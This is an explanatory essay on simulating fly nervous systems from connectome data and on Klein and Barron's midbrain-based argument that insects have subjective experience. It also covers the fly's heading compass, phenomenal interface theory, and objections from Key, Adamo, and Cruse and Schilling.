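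Guan and colleagues also found a likely cause of the coordination. Many neurons that excite one muscle group also inhibit its opponent through an intermediate neuron, an arrangement that the physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed more than a century ago. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups at the same joint, while preserving each motor neuron's number of inputs, the score fell below zero in both maps. Swapping inputs within a muscle group left at least 81% of the original score. A stricter version also kept the strength of each motor neuron's input nearly the same. Coordination again collapsed in both maps, although the older map didn't meet every criterion the researchers had set in advance.

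A score of 0.31 is still far from complete alternation, and the effect was reliably strong only at the joint where the leg meets the body. The model also had no simulated body. Minnick and colleagues connected their untrained model of 172,433 neurons to one, NeuroMechFly. They had 20 virtual flies, each with different random inputs and starting conditions, search for 32 sources of odour behind walls in nine arenas. The flies reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% with rewired connections and about 7% for a random walk at the same speed. When the researchers replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the fly reached only 2%, so the success depended on continual feedback from the surroundings.

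This is the best evidence so far that a fly's wiring can guide a whole behaviour in a closed loop without training, but the researchers wrote the rule that turns neural activity into movement. That rule takes the fly's gait from the leg motor neurons and adjusts its turns according to a pair of steering neurons and the output of the mushroom bodies, which earlier experiments had linked to approach and avoidance. The result therefore shows that the wiring carries a useful signal from the nose to neurons the researchers already knew to be important, but not that the nerve cord could convert that signal into a correct turn by itself.

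Without a body, the same model had more mixed results. Minnick and colleagues stimulated 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour. Seven produced the expected effect and stopped producing it when rewired. One of the failures was in the escape reflex. The giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers take-off, should activate a motor neuron for jumping. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, because in a living fly the signal also crosses an electrical synapse. The pathway worked once the researchers added a substitute for the electrical synapse by hand.

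### Controls for models with trained parts

Most virtual animals will need some trained parts until researchers can measure how sensory neurons respond and how muscles pull. The simplest control for these models is to remove the connectome and send the sensor readings straight to the trained part. In the sphinx, the decoder would receive the joint angles directly. If the fly still walked, it would not need the worm's neurons to walk.

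To test the wiring itself, researchers must retrain the model for each shuffled network. Scrambling the wiring of a finished model isn't a fair test, because the decoder has adapted to one network's signals and may fail with another that would have worked just as well with its own training. Every version also needs the same amount of training and comparable starting values. Cho and colleagues cite Dhiman's study of the fly visual system, in which the real wiring's apparent advantage largely disappeared under such controls.

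Limiting the size of the trained part is a weaker safeguard, since the sphinx's decoder had to pass everything through 16 numbers and still produced realistic walking. Sending the sensory signals to the wrong neurons and retraining would be more informative. If the behaviour is just as good, the model doesn't depend on the fly's own sensory pathways.

Researchers can also activate or silence one type of neuron in the finished model, without retraining, and compare the result with the same experiment in living flies. Shiu and colleagues tested their brain model this way, and the method also works for models with bodies. For example, activating the steering neuron DNa02 on one side turns a living fly towards that side. In the silent network built by Minnick and colleagues, activating it increased the signals to the legs on that side, which turns the simulated body the other way. When they added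 random background activity to every neuron, activating DNa02 reduced those signals, as it should, although the effect fell just short of the threshold they had set in advance.

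## Why think that an insect brain supports experience?

The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron argue that insects have subjective experience because parts of their brains do the same job as the parts of the human brain that make people conscious. Many other arguments for insect experience start from behaviour. Klein and Barron's argument matters for simulations because it identifies particular circuits and what they would have to do. It builds on a theory of the vertebrate brain by the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker.

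### Merker's theory of the midbrain

Most theories of human consciousness concentrate on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Merker looked instead at the midbrain, a much older region at the top of the brainstem, and the structures around it. In *The liabilities of mobility*, Merker (2005) started from the contrast between what people are aware of and what they aren't. When someone turns their head, the image of the room sweeps across their eyes, but they see a steady room and aren't aware of the processing that steadies it. Merker inferred that consciousness arose to help mobile animals with centralised brains make decisions.

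Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, divides this decision-making into ranking needs, picking a target and choosing an action. The best answer to each depends on the others. A deer that is slightly more thirsty than hungry may still do better to eat if grass is in front of it and the stream is far uphill. Merker argues that a brain saves effort by handling all three in a common framework, where each can influence the others directly, rather than separately.

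Such a framework is hard to build because the information comes in different forms. The eyes detect where light falls on the retina, the body's position depends on the angles of its joints, and hunger has no location. Every movement also changes what the senses register. Merker proposes that the vertebrate brain solves the problem with a kind of simulation, in which a model of the body sits inside a model of the surroundings. The model of the surroundings stays steady when the body moves, and the animal's needs influence which things in it become targets.

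The simulation has a viewpoint, which in people seems to be inside the head, behind the bridge of the nose. Merker thinks this is the position we occupy when we are conscious. That would explain why we always see things from somewhere but never see the point we are looking from. It might also explain which needs we feel. Breathing is automatic, and we mostly don't notice it while our blood gases stay within normal limits. When they don't, we feel panic, and Merker suggests we feel it because we now have to act on our surroundings.

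The main candidate for the meeting place is the superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain. It contains stacked maps of space from vision, hearing and touch. It also receives signals about needs from the hypothalamus and about possible actions from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Merker adds that no motor nerve starts above the midbrain, so the cortex can influence behaviour only through a narrow stretch of brainstem. This makes the midbrain a plausible place for final decisions, but it doesn't show that experience arises there. Merker's case for that relies heavily on evidence from animals and people without a cortex.

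In Merker's theory, consciousness depends on how neurons are arranged, and their number affects only how rich the experience can be. This seems to allow for conscious insects, but in 2007 Merker doubted that insect brains were centralised enough. An ant's body can survive without its brain and still perform many of its complex behaviours when suitably stimulated.

### From the midbrain to the insect brain

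Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, applied the theory to insects anyway. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, restate the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In humans, the midbrain and connected structures beneath the cortex support the capacity for subjective experience.
2. They do so by combining information about the surroundings, the body's movements, its needs and its past into a unified model from the animal's own point of view, which guides its actions.
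3. The insect brain does the same kind of processing.
4. Therefore the insect brain also supports a capacity for subjective experience.

Klein and Barron accept that the cortex strongly influences what people experience, but claim that it doesn't determine whether people have the capacity to experience anything at all. They point out that many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and that the return of activity there predicts when patients will wake. Critics replied that one of the studies Klein and Barron cite also found that some cortical activity was necessary. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, answer that the study called this activity "minimal" and that almost all of it was in one area with strong links to deeper structures. But a small contribution can still be essential, so the evidence from anaesthesia alone doesn't establish the first premise.

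For the third premise, Barron and Klein match parts of the two kinds of brain by what they do:

| Job | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Keeping track of bodily needs | Hypothalamus and nearby nuclei | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Linking stimuli to past experience | Several areas of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
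| Settling the competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region connecting the others |

Insect and vertebrate brains look nothing alike, and Klein and Barron leave open whether these systems evolved separately. Crustaceans and arachnids also have versions of the central complex. Lampreys, primitive jawless fish, have the main parts of the vertebrate system. If both systems support experience, it could date back to the Cambrian period, more than 485 million years ago.

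Insects' small brains are less of an obstacle to experience than they might seem. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons in its brain and a human has about 86 billion, but insects use theirs efficiently. In a bee, a few broadly connected neurons do a job that in humans takes a reward centre larger than the bee's entire brain. Merker (2016), in *Insects join the consciousness fray*, agrees that the number of neurons isn't decisive. He cites an estimate that about 164,000 picture elements would be enough to represent everything a person sees with one eye in black and white, which is close to the number of neurons in the male fly's central nervous system.

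Merker also withdrew his objection about centralisation. Klein and Barron had pointed out that a small, chemically specific injury near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start moving of its own accord. This is compatible with the survival of the headless ant, because the nerve cord can produce many movements by itself, but an insect seems to need its brain to decide when to make them. Merker now considers the middle of the insect brain a plausible place for the kind of interface he described in vertebrates.

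In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2022) describes the whole case as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory. The argument could therefore fail if Merker's theory is wrong about people, or if the insect brain differs from the midbrain in a way that matters. Biologists can investigate the second possibility in some detail because they understand parts of the central complex unusually well.

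### The fly's compass

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) used calcium imaging to record activity in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the central complex at the centre of the fly's brain. They fixed the fly's head in place and recorded while the fly walked on a ball floating on air. When the fly turned the ball, the virtual scene around it turned too.

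Only one patch of the ring was active at any moment. As the fly turned, the patch moved round the ring like a compass needle. It followed a bright vertical bar for more than two minutes, according to *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* (Cope, Sabo and colleagues, 2017). In darkness the patch still followed the fly's turns, but less and less accurately. When the fly stood still in the dark, the patch stayed where it was, so the ring seems to store the fly's last heading.

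The same heading corresponds to a different place on the ring in each fly, and that place can change between experiments. Seelig and Jayaraman's screen covered only 270° of the fly's surroundings, yet the patch moved around the entire ring. Cope and colleagues suggest that the fly learns to line up its compass with the landmarks around it.

A network called a ring attractor can produce this behaviour. Nearby neurons excite one another, and every neuron inhibits the whole ring. Cope and colleagues modelled it with one neuron for each of the ring's 16 wedges. If $r_i$ is the activity in wedge $i$, then

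$$\tau\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + E_i - 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{16} r_k + d_c\,r_{i-1} + d_a\,r_{i+1} + w\,p_i$$

$$E_i = 0.6\,r_i + 0.35\,(r_{i-1}+r_{i+1}) + 0.225\,(r_{i-2}+r_{i+2})$$

$E_i$ is the excitation from the wedge itself and its neighbours, and the sum is the inhibition. The signals $d_c$ and $d_a$ push activity clockwise and anticlockwise, $p_i$ is the input from landmarks, $w$ is its weight, and $\tau$ sets how fast the ring responds.

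With these numbers, a single patch of activity survives without any outside input. Activity lasts only if each active neuron receives at least as much as it loses through the term $-r_i$. If all 16 neurons have the same activity $r$, each receives $1.75r$ of excitation and $1.6r$ of inhibition. The net input is $0.15r$, less than the $r$ each neuron loses, so the activity dies away. If only four neighbouring neurons are active, the inhibition is just $0.4r$. The middle two receive $1.525r$ of excitation, so their net input is $1.125r$, which exceeds their loss. Neurons on the far side receive only inhibition and stay silent.

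Cope and colleagues chose the excitation to reproduce the width of the patch in real flies, about 82°, so this match isn't evidence for the model. The stronger evidence came from finding neurons that have the same function as $d_c$ and $d_a$.

### What happens when a fly turns 90 degrees

Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues identified these shifting neurons in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017). The compass neurons carry the active patch from the ring to a second structure, the protocerebral bridge, where it appears once on the left and once on the right. Shifting neurons on the left side of the bridge send it back to a neighbouring position on the ring, clockwise of the original, and those on the right send it back anticlockwise of the original.

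Suppose a fly in complete darkness turns 90° to the right in one second. The wedges are numbered 1 to 16 clockwise, each covers 22.5°, and the patch starts at wedge 10.

- Before the turn, the left and right shifting neurons are about equally active. They pull the patch equally in both directions, so it stays put.
- As the fly turns, the right-hand shifting neurons fire faster and the left-hand ones fire more slowly. The patch starts to move anticlockwise, opposite to the fly's turn.
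- It crosses one wedge every quarter of a second. After a second it has moved 90 ÷ 22.5 = 4 wedges and reached wedge 6.
- When the fly stops, the two sides balance again. The patch stays at wedge 6, which now represents the new heading.

The patch passes through the positions between its old one and its new one, just as an animal turning from north to south passes through the directions in between (Simons Foundation, *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, 2017).

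In a real fly the shift is rarely exact. If the patch moved 5% too little, the compass would be wrong by 4.5° after this turn and by 45° after ten similar turns in the same direction. In the light, a familiar landmark would correct the error. In darkness the error would build up, and the researchers recorded such drift.

Turner-Evans and colleagues recorded from single shifting neurons, which fired on average 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in one direction than in the other. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) adds evidence of cause and effect. Without the shifting neurons, the compass doesn't follow turns properly in the dark, and artificially activating them moves the patch in a predictable direction.

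### Telling your own movement from the world's

Turning creates another problem in the light. When the fly turns right, the image of its surroundings slides to the left across its eyes, exactly as if the world had turned left. To tell these apart, the brain can use an efference copy, a copy of the motor command that predicts how the movement will change what the fly sees. In simplified form, the calculation is a subtraction:

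$$\omega_{\text{outside}} = \omega_{\text{image}} - \omega_{\text{predicted}}$$

Here $\omega$ is a speed of rotation in degrees per second, with movement to the right positive. In the turn above, the image moves at −90 and the copy predicts −90, so the difference is zero and the fly treats its surroundings as still. If another fly is moving to the right at 20, its image moves at −70. Subtracting the predicted −90 leaves +20, the other fly's true movement. If a gust of wind spins the fly to the right at the same speed as the turn, there is no command and so no prediction. The whole −90 remains, and the fly can use it to steer back.

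Klein and Barron treat this correction as central to their case because it separates what the animal does from what happens to it. They also argue that an active animal does best to make the correction once, in a single model that serves all the senses. But the evidence they cite for efference copies in flies, a 2015 study by Anmo Kim and colleagues, comes from motion-sensitive neurons in the visual system. Flies therefore seem to make at least some of the correction within vision, before the signals reach the central complex.

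### How well does the central complex match the midbrain?

Besides tracking heading, the central complex receives input from several senses and influences movement, as Klein and Barron's comparison requires. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* (Varga, Kathman and colleagues, 2017) reviews the evidence from experiments on cockroaches. Neurons in the region respond to touch on the antennae, light and moving patterns. Some increase their firing before the animal changes speed, and stimulating the same places makes it change speed. When researchers injected a local anesthetic into the region, the cockroaches mostly stopped turning to follow moving stripes. Their responses returned after about half an hour, as the drug wore off. Injecting a salt solution had no such effect.

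The central complex matches the superior colliculus less closely. Rats also have neurons that signal which way the head is pointing, much like the fly's compass. Varga and colleagues place them in parts of the thalamus, the striatum and the regions around the hippocampus, but don't list the superior colliculus. Some anatomists compare the central complex to the basal ganglia instead. This doesn't refute Barron and Klein, who compare whole systems and don't need each part to have an exact counterpart. But the best-understood function of the central complex, tracking heading, is evidence that insects and mammals solve a similar navigation problem, and only indirect evidence that the central complex does the colliculus's job.

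The patch on the ring acts as a compass, representing the fly's direction relative to the world, but Merker's theory requires a point of view, a space centred on the animal in which the fruit is ahead and the wall is to the left. The brain can convert one into the other. If a fly is heading in the direction 120° and its goal lies at 30°, subtracting the heading from the goal gives −90°, a quarter turn to the left. In 2016, Merker left open whether the insect's senses, needs and possible actions are all represented together in one such space, and called for recordings to find out.

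### How hunger changes what a smell is worth

A compass can't tell a fly whether to approach something. For that, it also needs the values that its mushroom bodies have learnt.

Each smell activates a small share of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons in the mushroom bodies. These connect to output neurons, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids the smell. If the fly finds sugar at the same time, neurons that release dopamine or related chemicals signal a reward, and the connections from the active Kenyon cells change. When the fly meets that smell again, the same cells produce a different output, so the smell now has a value that depends on the fly's past.

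The value of a smell also depends on the fly's current state. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, cite work showing that modulatory neurons change the output of the mushroom bodies so that food smells attract a fly only when it is hungry. They add that flies learn about food only when hungry. A fly that has just eaten can therefore ignore a smell it would have followed when hungry, although it detects the same molecules.

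To turn this value into movement, the fly has to combine it with a direction. In Klein and Barron's account, the mushroom bodies determine whether an object is attractive, the central complex represents where it is, and together they influence whether the fly turns towards it or away. The main source for this link, *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* (Goulard, Buehlmann and colleagues, 2021), presents a computational model. The model is good evidence that the two regions could work together this way, but weaker evidence that they do so in a living insect.

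### Phenomenal interface theory

In their 2025 theory, Klein and Barron try to explain why a brain would need to combine all this information, and why doing so might involve experience. They describe their earlier work as a loose generalisation of Merker's ideas. The 2025 theory describes the process more abstractly.

Their example is a bee looking for food. She has to collect nectar and pollen, save enough energy to get home, and avoid predators. The value of each flower depends on her hunger and on what the colony lacks. Each choice affects the next, since flying to one patch uses energy and takes her further from another. The main reward comes only when she returns to the hive, long after most of the actions that earned it.

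Engineers call this a multi-objective decision problem. It is particularly difficult if the animal can't convert its objectives into points and add them up. Suppose the bee has time to visit one of three patches. The first offers 10 units of nectar, the second 10 of pollen, and the third 4 of each. If the colony urgently needs at least 3 of each, only the mixed patch meets that need, but no fixed weighting of nectar and pollen would select it. With equal weights, the mixed patch scores 8 and the others score 10. If nectar counts double, the mixed patch scores 12 and the nectar patch 20.

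The bee therefore has to keep the objectives separate for longer. For every action open to her, she needs a list of expected results, such as how much nectar, pollen and danger it will bring. The phenomenal interface is whatever process in the brain produces these lists. Klein and Barron call it $\pi$:

$$\pi(\text{senses},\ \text{bodily state},\ \text{learnt values}) = \{(a_1,\mathbf{q}_1),\ (a_2,\mathbf{q}_2),\ \dots\}$$

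Each $a$ is a possible action, and each $\mathbf{q}$ is its list of expected values. To calculate these lists, the brain has to correct sensory information for the animal's own movement, combine information from different senses, and relate it to the body's needs. Klein and Barron's central claim is that the brain does this by transforming all this information into one common framework. Unlike Merker's simulation, the framework doesn't have to resemble a map, and each species can learn or evolve its own version.

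According to the theory, experience belongs to the stage where the animal works out what its options are worth. Choosing an action from the lists and learning from the result are separate, later steps. An insect might choose by a rule of thumb, such as continuing with its present activity unless something much better turns up.

The difficulty of foraging is a reason to look for an interface in the insect brain, but it does not establish that there is one. Klein and Barron say that bees solve problems that may have no practical exact solution. A bee only has to do well enough to survive, though, and a collection of simpler rules might achieve that without a common framework. The case for an interface therefore depends on the evidence from the central complex and mushroom bodies.

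### A view from here

Klein and Barron argue that a brain with such an interface has two basic features of subjective experience. It represents the world from a point of view, and things in that world matter to the animal.

They derive the point of view from an idea of the mathematician Henri Poincaré. An animal can reverse some changes in its senses by moving. If a flower slips to the left of a fly's view, the fly can turn left to bring it back to the centre, but no turn will bring back a light that has gone out. The movements that reverse sensory changes form a structure like that of space, with the animal's position as its origin. Vision adds depth, since nearby objects shift more than distant ones when the animal moves, and nearby objects hide those behind them.

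This perspective doesn't require a concept of oneself. A fly can represent a banana as ahead without thinking of itself as facing the banana. Klein and Barron call this a *de hinc* representation (Latin for "from here"), a term they borrow from the philosopher Susanna Schellenberg. The fly's needs and memories then make some things around it attractive and others repellent. No other fly has exactly the same history and hunger, so the result is particular to that individual.

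Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in certain kinds of brain structure is enough for consciousness, and then try to describe what those structures do. If the description shares features with experience, such as having a point of view, they count that as evidence for it. They don't try to show from first principles why any processing should feel like something.

They compare this with the work of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan. He explained why some traits tend to be inherited together by assuming that genes lie on chromosomes, long before anyone knew how chromosomes carried hereditary information. The comparison is a fair defence of working with an incomplete theory. But Morgan could test his assumption by counting how often two traits appeared together in a fly's offspring, and there is not yet a similar test for whether a fly with a phenomenal interface has experiences.

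### Why the worm doesn't qualify

According to Klein and Barron, *C. elegans* has no subjective experience, even though it has a centralised nervous system, senses its own bodily state, learns, and remembers. It also responds less to food after eating, so it too does something like valuing food more when hungry.

Klein and Barron excluded worms in 2016 because they lack spatial senses. A worm can follow a chemical towards its source, but it can't tell where objects are relative to itself or to one another, so it can link two stimuli only if they occur together. The difference shows in how hungry animals behave. A hungry ant or bee goes back to a place where it found food before, even if there is none there now, whereas a hungry worm moves around more, but in random directions.

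In the 2025 version, Klein and Barron give a more abstract reason. They write that the worm's different drives operate largely in parallel and inhibit one another, and that nothing converts them into a common framework. They add that weighting drives in parallel amounts to adding up points, which can't solve problems like the bee's choice of patch.

That last step is doubtful. When two drives inhibit each other, a small advantage for one can shut the other down completely, so the result isn't a simple weighted sum. Insects also seem to choose between actions through this kind of competition. The worm's lack of spatial senses is a better reason for treating it differently, though it matters only if experience requires a spatial point of view. A creature that felt warmth or hunger with no sense of where anything was would be a counterexample, and such a creature isn't obviously impossible.

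The same test excludes some animals that seem like better candidates for experience than worms. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt their prey, but each sense organ influences the nearby muscles separately. They have no central place where the information could come together, so they fail Klein and Barron's test.

Not everyone accepts a line between conscious and non-conscious animals. Andrews (2025) cites philosophical arguments that every living animal is conscious, and suggests that consciousness began with early social behaviour. On that view, the worm would be conscious, and Klein and Barron would have described a later, spatial form of experience and mistaken it for the most basic form. Mallatt and Feinberg (2016) support Klein and Barron and accept that insects are probably conscious, but even they consider parts of Merker's theory controversial.

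### Does the same function mean the same experience?

Several critics asked why the insect brain should support any experience, even if it performs the same function as the human midbrain. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson calls creatures that might have the function without the awareness "natural zombies", and bees could be an example.

Klein and Barron reply that they are materialists who expect science to close the apparent gap between brain function and feeling. They compare it to the gap people once saw between living and non-living matter, which closed as biologists worked out how bodies function. They also reject the rule that scientists should never credit an animal with experience if a simpler explanation of its behaviour is available. The rule assumes that experience is an advanced capacity, but whether it is advanced or ancient is the question in dispute. Their answer is reasonable,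 but it only removes an argument against insect experience.

The argument for insect experience is that if people and insects don't differ in the relevant kind of processing, they can't differ in their capacity for experience. This follows only if that processing produces experience in people by itself. The human midbrain has many other properties that might also be necessary, including its chemistry, its rhythms and its connections to a cortex. Human brains also do much similar processing without any awareness. Merker's original observation was that people never experience the calculations that steady their view of the world. Performing such calculations therefore can't be enough for experience, and the theory has to explain why some of their results are conscious.

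The answer also depends on how closely two processes must resemble each other to count as the same. A very general description would also fit a slime mould or a robot vacuum cleaner, since both sense their surroundings and select a movement. To exclude these, Klein and Barron require that a system solve the problem in the right way. But a very specific description would not fit both the central complex and the human midbrain, because they work differently too. The theory needs a description of $\pi$ that covers both a bee and a person but excludes the vacuum cleaner. Klein and Barron think such a description exists, but they call the function itself "as yet unknown".

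Until someone supplies that, it is hard to judge how strong the case for insects is. The evidence on pain shows why. Signals about injury seem to reach the mushroom bodies and the central complex largely in parallel, with little sign of a network that combines them. Parallel processing was one of the reasons for excluding the worm. The work on hunger and steering suggests that insects may well combine other kinds of information more thoroughly, but it would be surprising if experience were based on a common framework that left out injury.

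Merker proposes an experiment to look for an insect equivalent of the absence seizure, which in people interrupts consciousness for a few seconds while automatic actions such as walking sometimes continue. In the insect equivalent, routine movements would continue but flexible, spontaneous behaviour would stop. Finding such a state would suggest that insects also have two ways of being awake. Merker thinks this is about as close to demonstrating insect experience as an outside observer is likely to get.

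## How strong are the objections, and what does insect behaviour add?

Klein and Barron's case that insects are conscious depends on the claim that structures beneath the cortex give people the capacity to experience anything at all. Key, Zalucki and Brown reject that claim in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021), and also argue that a fly's brain lacks the circuits needed to feel pain. They don't think every conscious animal must have a cortex, so their conclusion about flies could be wrong even if they are right about people.

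### Does human experience depend on the cortex?

Damage to the cortex removes particular kinds of experience. People who lose the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, usually go blind, though some people with damage there see flashes of light when researchers stimulate higher visual areas, which are further along the visual pathway. Damage to some of these higher areas impairs colour vision. Soldiers who returned from the Second World War with shrapnel wounds to the cortex had lost feeling. By contrast, removing the superior colliculus, the part of the midbrain that matters most in Merker's theory, has only a modest effect on vision in rodents and monkeys.

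Klein and Barron can accept most of this, because their claim is about the capacity for experience, not its contents. To test it, someone would have to remove the cortex and look for any remaining experience.

The closest human equivalent is a series of operations that Merker describes. In the mid-20th century, Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper treated severe epilepsy by removing large areas of cortex, using only local anaesthetic so that they could talk to the patient throughout. After 750 operations, they reported that removing the tissue took away information or abilities but never interrupted the patient's consciousness. But each removal that Merker illustrates was on one side of the brain, and the other side may have been enough to keep the patient conscious.

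Penfield and Jasper also accidentally triggered seizures when they stimulated the cortex. They saw every kind of seizure except the full pattern of an absence seizure, which briefly interrupts consciousness. Jasper and another colleague had produced that pattern in cats by stimulating the thalamus, deep in the brain. Penfield and Jasper suspected that a central system below the cortex was responsible. Merker accepts that later work has qualified their account.

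Experiments on rats go further because researchers can remove nearly the whole cortex. Merker reports that rats that recover from this operation stand, climb, groom, swim, play and defend themselves. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups to maturity, though less skilfully than other mothers. Key and colleagues don't dispute the behaviour, but they object to inferring consciousness from it, because many responses are reflexes that also occur in unconscious animals and in people under ether. That objection is fair for a flinch or a swallow but less convincing for raising a litter, which takes weeks and many different actions.

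Merker's human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cortex before birth. He spent a week with five such children and their families. The children smiled, laughed and fussed, turned towards familiar people, and seemed to prefer particular toys or tunes. Merker concluded that they were conscious.

Key and colleagues reply that Merker recorded impressions, without brain scans to show how much cortex each child had or systematic tests of what they could sense. Most children with the condition die in infancy, so those who survive may be unusual. Many also keep some cortex, and a young brain can reorganise itself around an injury. Merker answers that the remaining cortex doesn't match the children's abilities, since it is often visual but the children generally hear better than they see. This makes it less likely that the remaining cortex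 explains all their abilities, but only scans and tests of the same children could rule that out.

Extensive damage to the cortex on both sides usually leaves an adult in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness. Merker argues that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives input from the cortex. Damage to parts of the brainstem can put an animal into a coma, but those who think the cortex produces experience can answer that the brainstem only keeps the cortex active. These injuries show that an adult human normally needs both to be conscious, but not which of the two produces experience.

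Part of the disagreement is about what behaviour can prove. Key and colleagues follow the 19th-century physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who removed frogs' forebrains and found that the frogs ignored prey even when starving. Goltz held that an animal that doesn't respond to a stimulus probably doesn't feel it, but that a response proves nothing. By this rule, monkeys that stop reacting to what is in front of them after losing large areas of cortex count as blind, but a rat that raises pups without a cortex doesn't count as conscious. The rule helps prevent wishful thinking, but it also means that no animal behaviour could support Merker's view.

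Mallatt and Feinberg have suggested that both sides may be partly right. When the cortex evolved, it may have taken over jobs from older structures, leaving mammals dependent on it. A mammal with a damaged cortex would then be a poor guide to an animal whose ancestors never had a cortex. If so, the human evidence can't rule out insect experience, but it gives less support to Klein and Barron's comparison.

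### Does a fly have the circuits for pain?

Key and colleagues therefore look for a type of circuit instead of a particular part of the brain. They start from three principles: neurons work through specific circuits, process information in stages, and carry out those stages in separate regions. They then propose that a brain can feel a stimulus only if it monitors its own processing of that stimulus.

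The monitor they have in mind is a forward model, a circuit that learns to predict what another circuit will do. Suppose a burn produces a signal $S$, and the pathway that processes it produces a response $R$. The first forward model receives a copy of $S$ and predicts the response. A second model predicts the first model's prediction, using information $G$ from the rest of the brain as well. In simplified form:

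$$P_1 = f_1(S) \qquad\qquad E_1 = R - P_1$$

$$P_2 = f_2(S, G) \qquad\qquad E_2 = P_1 - P_2$$

A separate region, the comparator, calculates each error by subtraction. If the first model predicts a response of 7 and the pathway produces 10, the error is 3, and the model adjusts to improve its next prediction. Each prediction also influences the level below. Key and colleagues argue that one forward model isn't enough, because the cerebellum uses such models to control movement and people can be conscious without a cerebellum. They consider two levels necessary but not sufficient, and leave open what would turn the second prediction into a feeling.

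Key and colleagues began with fly larvae, which escape by bending and rolling like a corkscrew when something burns or pierces them. Sensory neurons in the skin activate neurons in the nerve cord, which activate the motor neurons. This circuit can produce the escape movement without the brain, and they found no second pathway monitoring it.

The mushroom bodies look more promising. When a larva learns that a smell predicts something harmful, dopamine neurons compare the harmful signal with the mushroom bodies' output and send back the difference. This resembles the comparator in the equations. Key and colleagues reject these neurons as a candidate because they mix signals about smell and harm, and belong to the learning circuit instead of monitoring it from outside. They add that flies still respond to harmful stimuli when researchers destroy the mushroom bodies or silence these dopamine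 neurons.

In adult flies, Key and colleagues considered the fan-shaped body, a layered part of the central complex. Hu and colleagues showed in 2018 that electric shocks to the legs activate neurons there. Flies avoided an electrified corridor less when the researchers inhibited some of these neurons, and activating them was enough to cause avoidance. The same neurons help a fly avoid a smell it has learnt to associate with shocks. Since no shock occurs at that moment, Key and colleagues infer that the neurons control movement and don't produce pain. They point out that a person responding to a warning signal alone doesn't feel pain either. But the person may well feel afraid, so the experiment doesn't rule out every unpleasant experience.

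Key and colleagues conclude that flies and other insects with similar brains can't feel pain. They call the conclusion provisional because both their model and the available maps may be incomplete. The maps have improved much since 2021, and researchers could now search whole-brain connectomes for the circuits Key and colleagues describe.

Key and colleagues' argument is weaker when they extend it from pain to experience in general. They examined only the pathways for harmful stimuli, but a fly might consciously see or feel hungry without feeling pain. Vision would be a better place to look, because flies seem to predict how their own turns will change what they see. This shows that a fly's brain can compare a prediction with a sensory signal, though it is not the two-level system that Key and colleagues require.

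They also exclude neuromodulators as too slow for experience, since these take seconds to act. But some neuropeptides in the worm act in less than a second, and a mood or a craving doesn't need millisecond timing.

### The letters of 2016 and the walking robot

In 2016, *PNAS* published three letters criticising Barron and Klein's paper, and the critics developed their points in the journal *Animal Sentience*. Key wrote one of the letters with Robert Arlinghaus and Howard Browman. He argued in a longer commentary, *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016), that a conscious nervous system needs "observer" networks that represent its own sensory processing.

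Klein and Barron replied that this comes close to putting a small brain inside the brain to watch what happens there. They added that if Key only meant networks that summarise sensory signals or feed back on earlier stages, insects have both. Neurons in a bee's smell and vision centres produce such summaries. In 2021, Key and colleagues described a more precise requirement, forward models, and it is harder to say that insects meet it.

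Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour, wrote the second letter, *Subjective experience in insects* (2016). She objected that Klein and Barron define subjective experience so broadly that some modern robots might qualify. She also argued that if experience requires extra neurons, natural selection is less likely to favour them in insects than in mammals, because they would be a proportionately greater burden on an animal with such a small brain.

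Klein and Barron think experience comes with the processing a mobile animal needs anyway, in which case it wouldn't require extra resources. Adamo asks what a robot would gain from feeling pain, and they answer that pain lets an animal weigh an injury against its other needs, whereas a reflex only makes it withdraw. They even call it obvious that insects feel pain in the basic sense of a sensation that protects the body. They argue that if insects are conscious at all, nobody would seriously doubt that they feel hunger, and pain is the same kind of bodily sensation. But a robot could also weigh damage against other goals, so the usefulness of this ability doesn't show that an animal with it feels anything.

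In the third letter, Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse, who build insect-inspired walking machines, offered a six-legged robot run by their controller, reaCog. *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?* (Cruse and Schilling, 2013) describes how reaCog combines a walking system with insect-like navigation. The controller also contains a model of the robot's body, which it can use to test a movement internally before the robot makes it. This lets the robot plan ahead and invent new behaviours.

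Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, argue that reaCog does what Barron and Klein say matters, because it models itself in its surroundings and selects actions accordingly. It should therefore have experiences if Barron and Klein are right. Cruse and Schilling see no grounds for saying that it does, because nobody knows which kinds of neural activity produce experience.

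Klein and Barron answer that the relevant function has to solve problems close to those that living animals evolved to solve, including keeping the body healthy. A walking robot without anything like hunger would fall short. But engineers could easily add a battery gauge and a drive to recharge, and Klein and Barron would then have to accept that the robot might be conscious or explain why a battery doesn't count as a need. On the broader complaint, they reply that the problem of consciousness is hard because nobody yet knows what a satisfying answer would look like, and that comparing animal brains is a way to find out.

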